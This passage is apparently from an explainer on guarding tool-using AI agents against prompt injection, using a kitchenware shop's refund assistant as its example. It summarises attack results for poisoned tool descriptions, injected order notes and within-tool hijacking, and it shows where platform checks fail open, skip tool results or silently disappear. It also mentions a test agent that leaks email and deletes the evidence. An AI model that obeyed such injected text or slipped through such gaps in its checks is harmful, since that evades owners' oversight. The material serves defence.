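Kariyappa and colleagues at NVIDIA compared PIPES with three other defences. The first, an action reviewer, is a language model that reads each proposed tool call along with the user's request and recent history. The second, PromptArmor, deletes injected instructions from returned data. The third, DRIFT, plans which tools the task needs, removes injected text and checks proposed calls against the plan.

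The attacker in these tests was much stronger than the one in ChannelGuard's tests. It was a language model that had ten attempts at each target and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence after each failure. The table below gives averages for an agent running on Google's Gemma 4 31B. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, and AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. Usefulness is the score for completing tasks when there is no attack.

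| Defence | What it checks | VitaBench: attack success | VitaBench: usefulness | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89.4% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Action reviewer | Proposed calls | 38.6% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor | Returned data | 19.1% | 85.8% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT | Both | 17.9% | 84.4% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
| PIPES | Returned data | 2.8% | 85.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% |

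Across all six domains, PIPES reduced attack success from 84.7% to 2.3%. With a second agent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, attack success fell from 21.6% to 1.1%. Average usefulness didn't fall with either model.

On VitaBench, the action reviewer did not reduce usefulness, but it let through more than a third of the attacks. On AgentDyn, it stopped nearly all of them but also interfered with legitimate work, and usefulness fell from 95% to 70% in both the shopping and GitHub domains. Each domain has only 20 tasks, so the drop amounts to five more failed tasks in each, though at that rate a shop would still have a lot of failed orders.

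Placement is only part of the explanation. PromptArmor checks returned data at the same point as PIPES, yet on AgentDyn it let through nearly half the attacks. PIPES uses more context in its check, namely what each field is for and why the agent requested the data.

Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to supply that knowledge by publishing field descriptions, but for these tests they wrote the missing ones themselves from documentation and up to ten harmless example values per field. A shop owner could probably describe one order record in half an hour, but the job would get harder with a dozen tools. The descriptions also can't show whether a plausible entry is true, so if a courier falsely records in the delivery field that a parcel arrived, PIPES may let it pass.

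The team tested its own defence and let the attacker control only one part of one response at a time. Its results are still better evidence for checking returned data than ChannelGuard's, because most of the attacks succeeded without a defence and the attacker could adapt to each defence.

### A poisoned tool description

The model also reads a description of each tool to decide when to call it. In n8n's workflow tool, the builder writes this description. When an agent connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, someone else writes it. A check on tool results won't cover the description, because the model reads it before calling any tool.

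Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested 32 poisoned tool descriptions on eight models, running each case five times. The descriptions presented a harmful action as a normal requirement of the tool. The team counted an attack as successful only if they found evidence in an isolated test system, such as a changed file or a server log, that the action had happened.

The average success rate ranged from 72% to nearly 100%, depending on the model. The agents usually completed the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Altering a familiar tool worked more often than adding a new one (95% versus 83%). All eight models are now old, and current ones may be harder to attack.

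The researchers then added a content filter based on Llama Guard to two of the models. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 84.4% with GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Liu and colleagues explain that such filters detect openly malicious requests, while these descriptions read like technical documentation. That explanation seems right for the small improvement on GPT-4o. They also suggest that the filter interfered with Gemini's own caution, but the increase amounts to about 3 runs out of 160 and could easily be chance. The paper doesn't specify which text the filter received, so the filter may have classified the poisoned descriptions as harmless or never received them.

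In either case, a general filter for harmful content is a poor substitute for a check designed for this text. The builder can at least read an outside tool's description before connecting it, and should read it again after an update. The description may show that the tool requests access it doesn't need, such as a kettle shop's delivery tracker requesting the customer list.

### What each extra check costs

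With all these gaps, it is tempting to put a check everywhere. But false alarms add up. If each check wrongly stops a share f of harmless runs, and the checks make their mistakes independently, then n checks together stop

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of harmless runs. One check with a 2% false alarm rate stops 2% of them. Three stop 5.9%, and eight, the number of points in Microsoft's specification, stop 14.9%. For a shop with 1,000 harmless messages a month, that means about 149 customers who don't get a proper answer, compared with 20 for a single check. To keep the total at 2% with eight checks, each one would need a false alarm rate of about 0.25%.

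The checks won't be fully independent. The total false alarm rate would range from 2%, if all eight made mistakes on the same runs, to 16%, if their mistakes never overlapped. Checks that look for similar words in related text will probably share some mistakes. But one check may run many times. If an agent calls tools five times, the same check runs on all five results. Adding one check on the message and one on the reply makes seven chances for a false alarm.

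ChannelGuard raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs on each open model, and one in 30 on GPT-5. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, though, and the harmless runs were trivia questions, which don't look much like a shop's order records.

Delay depends on the type of check. A ChannelGuard gate takes about 5 milliseconds to score a text. On the two open models, the input and tool gates together added about 78 milliseconds per run. Adding two more gates raised the delay to more than 270 milliseconds. The share of attacks that no gate blocked fell from 32% to 19% on Qwen, but only from 32% to 30% on Llama. At the default threshold, the gate before the final model never blocked anything. Hossain and colleagues suggest that three gates, on the user's message, tool results and memory, would be enough in practice.

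Checks that use a language model or an outside service take longer. NeuralTrust's block sends items one at a time, so a batch of 50 orders requires 50 calls. If the service stops responding, three attempts with a five-second limit on each can hold up a run for more than 15 seconds. A check on a tool result can't run alongside the model to save time, as an input check can, because it has to finish before the model reads the result.

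The extra computation depends on the number of model calls. In ByteChef, each model-based check makes one call per side it covers (the message or the reply), so four checks that cover both add eight calls per message. PIPES needs one call per tool response. ChannelGuard's gates need none, but its reviewer rated every worker's answer five times and used about 61% of all tokens in the runs with the open models. Blocking attacks early saves very little computation when only one message in 1,000 is an attack.

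### Removing suspect text instead of stopping the run

A check can remove only the suspect part of an order record instead of stopping the whole run. A false alarm then leaves the agent without one field, and the customer may still get a correct answer. This is probably one reason PIPES lost so little usefulness.

n8n's ready-made check can replace web addresses, secret keys, personal data and custom patterns with placeholders, and ByteChef's masking covers much the same list. Neither can remove a suspected prompt injection, because their jailbreak checks can only block. A builder who wants to remove one has to assemble that step from other blocks.

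Removal can also cause mistakes. Suppose an employee has written in the notes field that the customer already received a replacement kettle. If a check removes the note, the agent sees no sign that anything is missing and refunds $60 on top of the replacement. A visible marker in place of the text would help, since the agent could then ask an employee. Kariyappa and colleagues list warnings, blocking and human approval as alternatives to removal, but they tested only removal.

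Whether to remove a suspicious note or stop the run depends on what the agent will do next. If it will only tell the customer when the parcel will arrive, removing the note is reasonable. If it is about to issue a refund, the owner would do better to stop the run and have someone read the whole record.

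## Checks on actions before they run, including human approval

Even if every check on text misses an attack, the shop loses no money until the payment program runs. A check on the proposed refund runs just before that. For the kettle refund, the check receives the name of the tool, "refund", and two arguments, order 1042 and $60. It compares these with a rule or with the user's request, then allows the call, denies it or holds it for a person to review.

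A fixed rule might set a maximum amount, a list of allowed recipients or a limit on calls per day. Instructions hidden in the notes field can change the refund that the agent proposes, but the rule still blocks any refund outside those limits.

### Rules for the refund tool

Suppose the shop's owner sets these rules:

- The agent can't refund more than $300.
- Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.
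- A person has to approve any refund above $100.
- The agent can refund each order once, and can make ten refunds a day.

The table shows how they would deal with six bad refunds, assuming every text check has already missed the problem.

| Proposed refund | What went wrong | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| $600 on the $60 kettle | The agent made a mistake | Deny it (over $300) |
| $60 to a different card | Someone hid instructions in the notes field | Deny it (wrong card) |
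| $60 on order 1042, for the second time | The agent tried again after a slow response | Deny it (already refunded) |
| $250 on a mixer that works | The customer lied about damage | Hold it for a person |
| $60 on order 1024 instead of 1042 | The agent mixed up the numbers | Allow it |
| $60 on a kettle that works | The customer lied about damage | Allow it |

The mix-up gets through because nothing about the call looks wrong, and the card rule sends the money to a stranger. The owner could add a rule that the order must belong to the customer who is writing, but the check would need that customer's identity. A $90 refund on the $60 kettle would also pass unless the check looks up the price in the shop's records. Rules of this kind can't establish whether a kettle is really cracked.

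The rules still limit the damage. David C advises planning for an attacker who fully controls the model, and even that attacker could get at most ten $100 refunds a day, or $1,000, without human approval. The daily limit matters because an attacker who learns about the $100 threshold can keep each refund within it.

The owner could put these rules in the small workflow that serves as the refund tool, just before the payment block. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly advises programmers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect. If the owner later connects a second agent to the same tool, the rules will apply to that agent too.

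### Giving the agent less to misuse

Least permission means giving an agent only the access its job requires, so the owner doesn't need checks for tools that were never connected. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs the order lookup but not the refund tool. Even an assistant that handles complaints could write up each refund request and leave the payment to the owner, which would be manageable for a shop with a few refunds a week.

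The owner can also limit what a tool accepts or returns. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and the payment program always uses the original card, the model can't enter a wrong card number and the card rule becomes unnecessary. The lookup tool could return only the orders of the customer in the conversation, which would make it much harder for the agent to refund order 1024 by mistake.

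Permissions still matter if the checks don't run at all. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an August security bulletin, describes a flaw in a service for running agents that could let a logged-in user run an agent's tools without going through the model or its security controls. AWS says the flaw could affect only tools the owner had configured. An agent with no refund tool couldn't have issued a refund. A limit set with the payment company would also have helped, because it doesn't depend on the agent platform.

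### ToolFence: rules written for each request

Fixed rules suit a refund tool because the owner knows in advance what a proper refund looks like. They suit a general assistant less well. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, for example, the right recipient depends on the bill.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a check that writes new rules for each request. It works in three steps:

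1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools. It sees no emails, web pages or tool results. It lists which tools the task needs, where each sensitive argument must come from, and how often the agent may make each call.
2. An ordinary program compares every proposed call with that list. A sensitive value, such as an account number, must match the user's request or appear in the result of a particular tool from the same session. If that tool hasn't run yet, the program denies the call.
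3. If the agent proposes a step that the list doesn't cover, another language model reviews it and can add a permission. The agent then proposes the step again, and the program checks it as before.

Suppose the bill names the electricity company, but an email contains instructions to pay someone else. A hijacked agent calls the same payment tool with the same amount and changes only the recipient. Li and colleagues call this *within-tool hijacking*. A check on the tool's name alone would allow the payment, but ToolFence denies it because the recipient didn't come from the bill.

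The team tested ToolFence on four collections of tasks and attacks. These are the results for an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-max:

| Test | Where the attack comes from | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed when there is no attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Material the agent reads | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Material the agent reads, and memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
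| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Text spread across many records | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

ToolFence reduces usefulness only slightly. Under AgentDojo's attacks, the agent completed more tasks with ToolFence (62.1%) than without it (55.2%). When ToolFence blocks a call, it notifies the agent, which can then return to the user's task. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. All the agent models in these tests are old by now, so the rates for current models may differ.

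AgentLAB's attacks still succeeded almost 30% of the time. The attacker plants text in several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. The reviewing model may then grant overly broad permission. False information can also make the wrong action match the user's request, as the fake restaurant rating did in the PIPES example.

### Fixed rules or a model as reviewer

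Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed, testing on ASB with an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. The completion figures here are for tasks under attack, and time is relative to an agent with no defence.

| Check on proposed calls | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| A model reviews every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
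| Rules from the start of the task only | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| Rules, with a model reviewing the gaps | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| The same, without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |

A model that reviewed every call stopped most of the attacks but made the agent much slower. Rules without a reviewer stopped slightly more, but they also blocked unforeseen steps that the task needed, so the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence. Combining rules with a model reviewer did better and needed fewer than one model review per task on average.

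The last row matters most for builders because a list of allowed tools is the easiest rule to write. Attacks succeeded nearly five times as often without checks on the tools' arguments.

ToolFence treats the user's request as trustworthy and defends against everyone else. That assumption doesn't fit the shop, where the users are customers and one of them may ask for $600. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 5 of 285 unauthorised calls got through, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. They accept that checking where a value came from can't solve this. An assistant open to the public therefore needs limits set by its owner, whatever other checks it has.

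### LivePI: a gate on a working agent

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested a check on tool calls under more realistic conditions. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can use a computer's files and programs, on a real server. They gave it test email and chat accounts and a wallet with a small amount of cryptocurrency. Then they ran 169 attacks with aims such as forwarding private emails or transferring some of the cryptocurrency to the attacker.

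With no added defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against all five models. OpenClaw labelled messages from other people in the group the same way as messages from its owner, so the model had little to distinguish them by.

The defence filters text for typical attack phrases before the model reads it. A gate then checks each proposed tool call and allows it, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. The gate applies many rules to the tool's name and arguments and follows the strictest result. It also tracks the session so that, for example, after the agent has opened something sensitive, it holds any later call that could send data elsewhere.

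With OpenClaw running on GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues had added seven rules covering what these attacks targeted, such as wallets, firewall settings and email, and they say the result isn't a claim of general protection. They tested the filter and the gate only together. The 0% also counts calls that the gate held for human approval as failed attacks, so it depends on the person refusing them.

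The team ran 123 harmless tasks with the defence switched on to measure its effect on ordinary work. The agent made 899 tool calls, and the gate held eight and blocked one. These nine interruptions affected 1% of calls, or about 7% of tasks if each fell in a different task. The team didn't compare how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence, so its effect on usefulness is unknown. The interruption rate could be higher elsewhere, because the seven rules didn't cover many of the tools in these tasks.

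### What happens when the agent waits for a person

At an approval step, the pipeline waits for a person to allow an action. In OpenAI's toolkit for programmers, the run stops before the tool call and saves its state. The application shows the pending call to someone, who approves or rejects it. The run then continues from the same place, whether the decision took a minute or a day.

Human approval requires a person to review the call. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling an order prints the name of the tool and then approves the call automatically. That is fine for showing how the functions work, but if a builder copied it unchanged, every call sent for approval would go through without human review.

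An approval request that says only "Refund $250 on order 1077?" gives the owner almost no information for deciding. A useful screen would show the price, the card, any earlier refunds, the customer's message and the reason the check held the call. These details should come straight from the shop's records, because if hidden instructions have already diverted the agent, a summary it writes may be wrong in the same way as the refund.

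The owner then has to decide whether to deny the refund if nobody answers (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. This makes sense for refunds too, since the shop can apologise for a late refund more easily than it can recover a wrong one. The agent should tell the customer that a person is looking at the request, so that the customer doesn't keep asking. If the approval arrives the next day, the pipeline should apply the rules again before paying, in case an employee has already refunded the order by hand.

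Too many approval requests can defeat their purpose. ToolFence (Li et al.) cites Anthropic's experience with its coding agent to support the claim that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most prompts probably deserve approval, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But it does get harder to read a prompt carefully after a long run of harmless ones.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 refunds a month and two of them are wrong. An owner who has to approve all 200 will see 99 good requests for every bad one. With a $100 threshold for approval, the owner might have only 20 requests to read and could spend a few minutes on each. But a wrong refund of $60 would go through without anyone seeing it. I expect this is a good trade for most small shops, provided that the daily limit is low.

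### Do people notice when an agent has been manipulated?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice that something has gone wrong with an agent they are using. In the study, 303 people recruited online each did three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing the best job applicant, answering emails or booking a trip. The researchers had manipulated the agent in every task. For example, the recruitment agent read a CV with hidden instructions that changed its ranking, and the email agent leaked private information and then deleted the evidence.

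Each person saw one of three kinds of warning. The researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even when people had to acknowledge an alert, three-quarters of the responses showed no sign that they had noticed a problem. Far fewer people could explain what had happened than noticed something was wrong. The paper's headline figure for correctly identifying the attack is 2.7%.

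The participants were using an agent to get something done, and nobody asked them to approve or reject its actions. A shop owner reviewing a single refund, with the shop's own money at stake, may well do better. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes (101, 103 and 99 people, and 183, 60 and 60), so the difference between 20% and 25% doesn't mean much. The gap between the single notice and the other two warnings is larger and more believable.

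The alert helped most when people could check the output quickly. In a web search task, 50% of people who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those who saw the single notice. In the email task, the figure rose only from 9.3% to 15%. People who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

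An approval screen for refunds should therefore show the price paid next to the proposed amount, with any earlier refunds just below, so the owner can check them in a few seconds. For the $250 mixer, the owner would also need evidence from outside the order record, such as a photo of the damage.

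## What the platforms offer and what they switch on by default

If a builder publishes an agent without changing any safety settings, only the platform's default checks run. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Foundry and Google's CX Agent Studio (a platform for conversational agents) run some checks by default. On n8n, Dify, Flowise, Amazon Bedrock and ByteChef, no checks run until the builder adds or enables one.

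OpenAI's Agent Builder also left this to the builder. OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* on 3 June 2026 that Agent Builder would shut down on 30 November, a date that has now passed. It directs users to the Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents in code, or to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, which work from plain-language instructions. AWS closed its older agent service, now called Agents Classic, to new customers on 30 July 2026 and recommends the newer AgentCore.

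The Dify and Flowise documentation describes safety checks only for the user's input and the model's output, in Dify's *Sensitive Content Moderation* and Flowise's *Moderation*. Flowise's *Simple Prompt Moderation* describes a check that compares a message with a list of forbidden text before the model receives it. On Bedrock, builders can attach a check to an agent when they create or update it, according to AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent*. They can also attach one to a document store or to some blocks on a canvas, according to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

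In the table, "not stated" means that the platform's main pages on its checks give no answer.

| Platform | What it can check | On by default | What happens on a hit | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agent Builder | User message, final reply, and documents or tool results that leave a separate block; a person can approve actions | None | The run takes the branch the builder drew | Not stated |
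| n8n | User message, final reply, other text on a main-flow line; a person can approve tool calls | None | The run takes the "Fail" branch, or placeholders replace the text | Not stated |
| Dify | User message, final reply | None | The user gets a preset reply, or new text replaces the old | Unknown |
| Flowise | User message, final reply | None | The user gets an error message | Unknown |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Injection attempts; proposed tool calls, through an outside service | Protection against direct and indirect injection | The agent blocks the attack or stops | The outside check fails open by default; not stated for the built-in one |
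| Microsoft Foundry | User message, proposed tool call, tool result, final reply | Harmful-content filters on message and reply; jailbreak check on message | The platform blocks the content | Not stated |
| Google CX Agent Studio | Model input and output | A default set on both | The user gets a fixed or newly written reply, or another agent takes over | Not stated |
| AWS Bedrock | User message, final reply, document-store questions and answers; tool calls and results with extra work | None | A fixed message replaces the text, or the check masks part of it | Not stated |
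| ByteChef | User message, a person's answer to a tool, final reply | None | A fixed message replaces the text, or the check masks part of it | Fails closed |

None of these platforms documents a separate check on stored memory. None documents a check on tool results that is on by default either, with the possible exception of Copilot Studio, whose page doesn't specify what its built-in protection reads.

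### What the defaults leave out

Foundry's default filters check both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and block anything of medium severity or above. They also check prompts for jailbreaks, and replies for copyrighted text and code. Microsoft doesn't list indirect attacks among these defaults. If the kitchenware shop ran on Foundry's default settings, it would have a check designed to catch a customer's jailbreak attempt but none designed to catch instructions in an order's notes field.

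The owner could add a check that scans tool results for indirect attacks. When a program puts documents straight into a prompt, Microsoft's check can examine them only if they are wrapped in special tags. Another defence, spotlighting, encodes documents to help the model treat them as data. It is off by default, and Microsoft warns that it uses more tokens and that the model may mention the encoding in its reply. Spotlighting also works only on models, so adding it to an agent's settings gives no protection.

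Foundry's inheritance rule can also remove protection. An agent without its own set of checks uses its model's set, but a set assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. For example, if security staff add a check for indirect attacks to a model, and a builder then gives one agent a set that covers personal data but not indirect attacks, that agent loses the security staff's check.

Copilot Studio's defaults are broader, and Microsoft describes its agents as "secure by default". But Microsoft's page gives no detection rate for the built-in protection, so an owner would have to test whether it would stop a poisoned order record.

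Google's page describes several checks, including a guard against attempts to override instructions, a list of forbidden words and a safety filter with three levels. It doesn't specify which of these are in the default set or how strict they are. Google also offers a "supervisor" that looks for tool calls the agent should have made but didn't. In the shop, this might catch an agent that promises a refund without calling the refund tool, but it isn't designed to catch a refund the agent should never have proposed.

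Even an attached check on Bedrock can cover less than its owner expects. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* covers the interface that many programs use to send messages to Bedrock's models. When an application uses tools through this interface, the check reads prompts and the text of replies, but not tool results, tool descriptions or the arguments of proposed calls. It would therefore not read the notes field or the $60 refund.

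AWS acknowledges this gap. Its *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to add checks before the model runs, before each tool call and after each tool result. This method requires Python code, which rules out most of the builders this comparison covers. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes another check that a programmer can call at any point. That check returns only a score, so the programmer's code has to determine whether to block anything.

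AgentCore may suit non-programmers better. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces checks on calls that pass through a gateway, outside the agent's own code. The customer still has to write the policy, but can do so in plain language.

A platform can apply safety checks without making the builder choose where each one goes. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes checks that the builder sets once for a whole workflow. They cover prompts, model outputs and data from tools, in both testing and live use.

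### How names and layout steer the builder

OpenAI described Agent Builder's guardrail block as a way to set up "input monitors", but the block tested whatever the previous block produced. A guardrail placed after the agent checked the agent's reply. Builders could also check documents or tool results by putting a guardrail after the separate blocks for searching files or calling outside services.

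A builder who takes "input monitors" literally may put one guardrail after the start and assume that is enough. OpenAI's list of unwanted inputs includes hallucinations (facts a model has invented), which a builder would normally look for in a model's output.

Strictness settings can be just as confusing. n8n's manual describes a higher threshold for its jailbreak check as stricter, although raising the threshold lets more messages through. ByteChef correctly advises builders to lower a similar threshold to catch more.

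Foundry has the same problem with words instead of numbers. Microsoft labels the "Low" setting "Least restrictive" and the "High" setting "Most restrictive", but "Low" blocks the most because it flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content. Microsoft also advises builders to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, so a cautious builder who followed that advice would start with the weakest filter.

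Langflow, another visual platform, displays strictness as 1 minus the threshold, so moving the slider to the right makes the check stricter. This is easier to understand, but according to Langflow, a stored threshold of 0.75 appears on screen as 0.25. Anyone copying settings between these products could easily weaken a check while trying to strengthen it.

Some layouts hide checks or weaken their effect. ByteChef's guardrail slot appears only in the agent's advanced editor, so a builder who stays in the simple editor won't see it. In Informatica's *Flow controls*, adding a guardrails block automatically adds a merge block that rejoins the "Pass" and "Fail" branches. If the builder leaves the "Fail" branch empty, a run that fails the check continues as if it had passed. To stop the run, the builder has to add an end block to that branch.

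Flowable's *Adding Guardrails to an Agent* describes a safer variant, in which the agent step produces no answer when a guardrail finds a problem. The step still finishes normally and sets a flag for the builder's process to read. If the builder forgets to check the flag, the customer gets an empty reply instead of an unsafe one.

Advice about saving money also affects where builders place checks. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests that an application that retrieves documents may need to check only the user's input, not the search results. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* presents this as a way to reduce costs and improve performance. Skipping the check is reasonable for a returns policy that only the owner can edit, but a bad idea for search results from the open web. Builders can select parts of a prompt this way only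 in code, so those who use Amazon's visual console won't do it by accident.

Programmers can leave more text unchecked than they realize. AWS warns that in the Converse interface, marking one passage for checking makes the guardrail skip everything unmarked. But AWS also says on the same page that a word filter still checks the unmarked text. A programmer would have to test each kind of filter to know what it covers.

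Some products keep narrow defaults to avoid surprising existing users. Apache APISIX, a gateway that passes requests to models, checks only user messages unless someone sets it to check tool results too. According to its manual, this default preserves the previous behaviour. Langflow's current check still starts with personal data, passwords and jailbreaks selected, while its separate prompt injection check is off. New builders therefore get defaults chosen for earlier users.

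### Which agent a check covers: OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK attaches checks to agents and tools, so anyone who moves a pipeline there from Agent Builder has to learn new rules for when each check runs. An input check runs only if its agent is first in the chain, and an output check runs only if its agent gives the final answer. A tool check runs only on the tool it belongs to.

Suppose the shop's owner hires a programmer to rebuild the support assistant with three agents. A sorting agent reads each message, then hands complaints to a returns agent and everything else to an information agent. To be safe, the programmer attaches an input check and an output check to all three, and a tool check to the refund function. The following happens when a customer complains about the cracked kettle:

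| Check | Does it run? |
|---|---|
| Input check on the sorting agent | Yes, because this agent comes first |
| Output check on the sorting agent | No, because another agent writes the reply |
| Input check on the returns agent | No, because this agent isn't first |
| Output check on the returns agent | Yes, because this agent writes the reply |
| Both checks on the information agent | No, because it takes no part in the run |
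| Tool check on the refund function | Yes, on every call |

Only two of the six agent checks run. If the strictest input check is on the returns agent, which handles refunds, it doesn't run on this complaint. OpenAI explains that input checks are for user input, which enters at the first agent. But the returns agent may also receive text that the sorting agent wrote or fetched, and no input check runs on that text.

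A tool check can run before the call, after it, or both. It can allow the call, reject it with a message, or raise an error that ends the run. If it rejects a call beforehand, the tool doesn't run. If it rejects a result afterwards, the message replaces what the tool returned.

These checks apply only to function tools, which are functions the programmer supplies. They don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running system commands and editing files, even though those built-in tools can do a great deal of damage. OpenAI recommends human approval for system commands and file edits, and its approval steps still work when the tool belongs to an agent further down the chain.

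One page of OpenAI's SDK manual has an example that is supposed to block requests for maths homework, but its test is reversed. Copied unchanged, the code would let homework requests through and block all others. The same example on another OpenAI page has the correct test.

### Running a check alongside the agent or before it

The "runInParallel" setting controls whether the SDK runs the input check alongside the agent, which is the default, or makes the agent wait until the message passes the check (blocking mode).

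In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the check finishes, so no tool can run before then. In parallel mode, the agent and the check start together, so the check can stop the first tool call only if it finishes before the agent reaches that call.

Suppose the check takes half a second and the shop's agent takes two seconds to propose a refund. Parallel mode works here, because a bad verdict stops the run a second and a half before the payment. But if the check takes three seconds on a busy day, the refund goes out a second before the verdict arrives, even though the owner hasn't changed anything.

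Blocking mode would add half a second to each conversation. For 1,000 messages a month, each checked once, the shop's customers would wait about eight minutes in total. That delay is small enough to accept when the assistant can move money. Parallel mode makes more sense for an assistant with no tools, or one whose tools only look things up, as long as the lookups reveal nothing sensitive to outsiders.

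The programmer can also combine the two, running the message check in parallel and enforcing the spending limit with a check on the refund tool. The tool check always finishes before the payment, so a slow message check can no longer expose the shop to a $600 refund. The customer also gets a faster answer.

Google similarly lets builders choose whether its supervisors hold back the agent's response during the assessment or let it proceed. Microsoft estimates that each point where checks run in Foundry adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes five tool calls, with checks on the message, every call, every result and the reply, passes twelve such points, which would add 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to the run.

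### When the check itself breaks

A check can time out, lose its connection or return an answer that the platform can't read. The outside check in Copilot Studio is the clearest documented case of failing open, which means letting an action proceed when its check fails. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends the proposed call, recent messages and earlier tool results to a security service. The service can be Microsoft's own Defender, which also checks knowledge searches before they run, according to Microsoft (2026). If the service doesn't answer within one second, Microsoft explains, "the agent assumes approval".

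An administrator can change the error setting so that it blocks the query instead of letting the agent respond. However, according to a note on Microsoft's set-up page, the tool will run if no decision arrives within a second, and the note doesn't mention this setting. Pangea, whose security product connects to Copilot Studio, says the timeout follows the configured setting. That reading seems more sensible, but an administrator should confirm it by deliberately delaying the service's response.

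If 1% of answers arrive late and an agent makes five tool calls, there is about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one call goes ahead unchecked. During an outage, every call goes ahead unchecked.

The outside check has other gaps. It skips older "classic" agents. It can only allow or block a call, so when an administrator sets a rule in Pangea's product to mask personal data, the product reports the problem and lets the call through unmasked. The check also runs only before a tool call, not after it. The service may receive the result of an order lookup when the agent proposes its next call, but if the lookup is the last call, the result goes into the reply without passing through the service.

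ByteChef, by contrast, treats a message as a violation if one of its checks can't run, and returns the standard refusal. It labels these cases differently from actual violations in the log, so the builder can tell an outage from an attack. ByteChef also withholds the whole text if masking fails, because it might still contain personal data.

ByteChef has no fail-open setting, and its manual tells builders to fix or remove a check that keeps failing. An owner whose assistant has stopped answering customers may well choose to remove the check. MuleSoft's gateway, which can pass traffic through Amazon's checks, rejects requests when the check fails unless the customer turns on fail-open behaviour.

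Langflow's rule-based methods block text by default when a check fails to run, but the builder has to select one of them. The default method uses a language model, and the page doesn't cover how it handles a failure.

Failing closed usually does little harm to a small business. If a check is available 99.9% of the time, a shop that gets 1,000 messages a month would turn away about one customer because of an outage. A company that gets a million would turn away about 1,000, perhaps all within the same hour, so it might reasonably let simple delivery questions through while holding refunds.

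A check can also disappear without producing an error. Trend Micro, a security company, warns that if someone deletes a guardrail on Bedrock, the agents that used it keep its ID in their settings, so they look protected but have lost all their filtering. A fail-closed setting for timeouts wouldn't necessarily help, because these agents have no check left to time out.

### Strong defaults or the builder's choice

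Platforms have decent reasons not to switch on every check. When attacks are rare, most blocked messages can be harmless, and each extra check adds false alarms. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that customers also pay for each type of check they configure. When a check blocks a reply, they pay for the checks on both the prompt and the reply, and for the model's work. Some checks would also add little. For example, an assistant that only suggests recipes and has no tools would gain little from checks on tool use.

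Microsoft similarly argues that because agents have varied uses, builders should fit Foundry's checks to each agent's purpose instead of applying one default to all of them. Foundry's guided set-up uses the builder's answers to identify the relevant risks and place checks at the matching points. This could help people without security training, but only if they open the set-up.

The case for strong defaults is that builders notice unwanted checks much sooner than missing ones. Customers complain about false alarms, but if no check covers the notes field, the assistant works normally until someone exploits the gap. An owner who has never heard of indirect prompt injection has no reason to look for the setting.

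But the owner may respond to complaints by switching off every check, so a default check with many false alarms could leave the shop with less protection than a less strict one. Foundry limits this risk for its main harmful-content filters. Most customers can change how strict these filters are on messages and replies, but can't delete them. This restriction works for filters that do broadly the same job in every application. It would be harder to justify for a general check on tool results, since the most effective one in the PIPES tests needed to know what each field was for.

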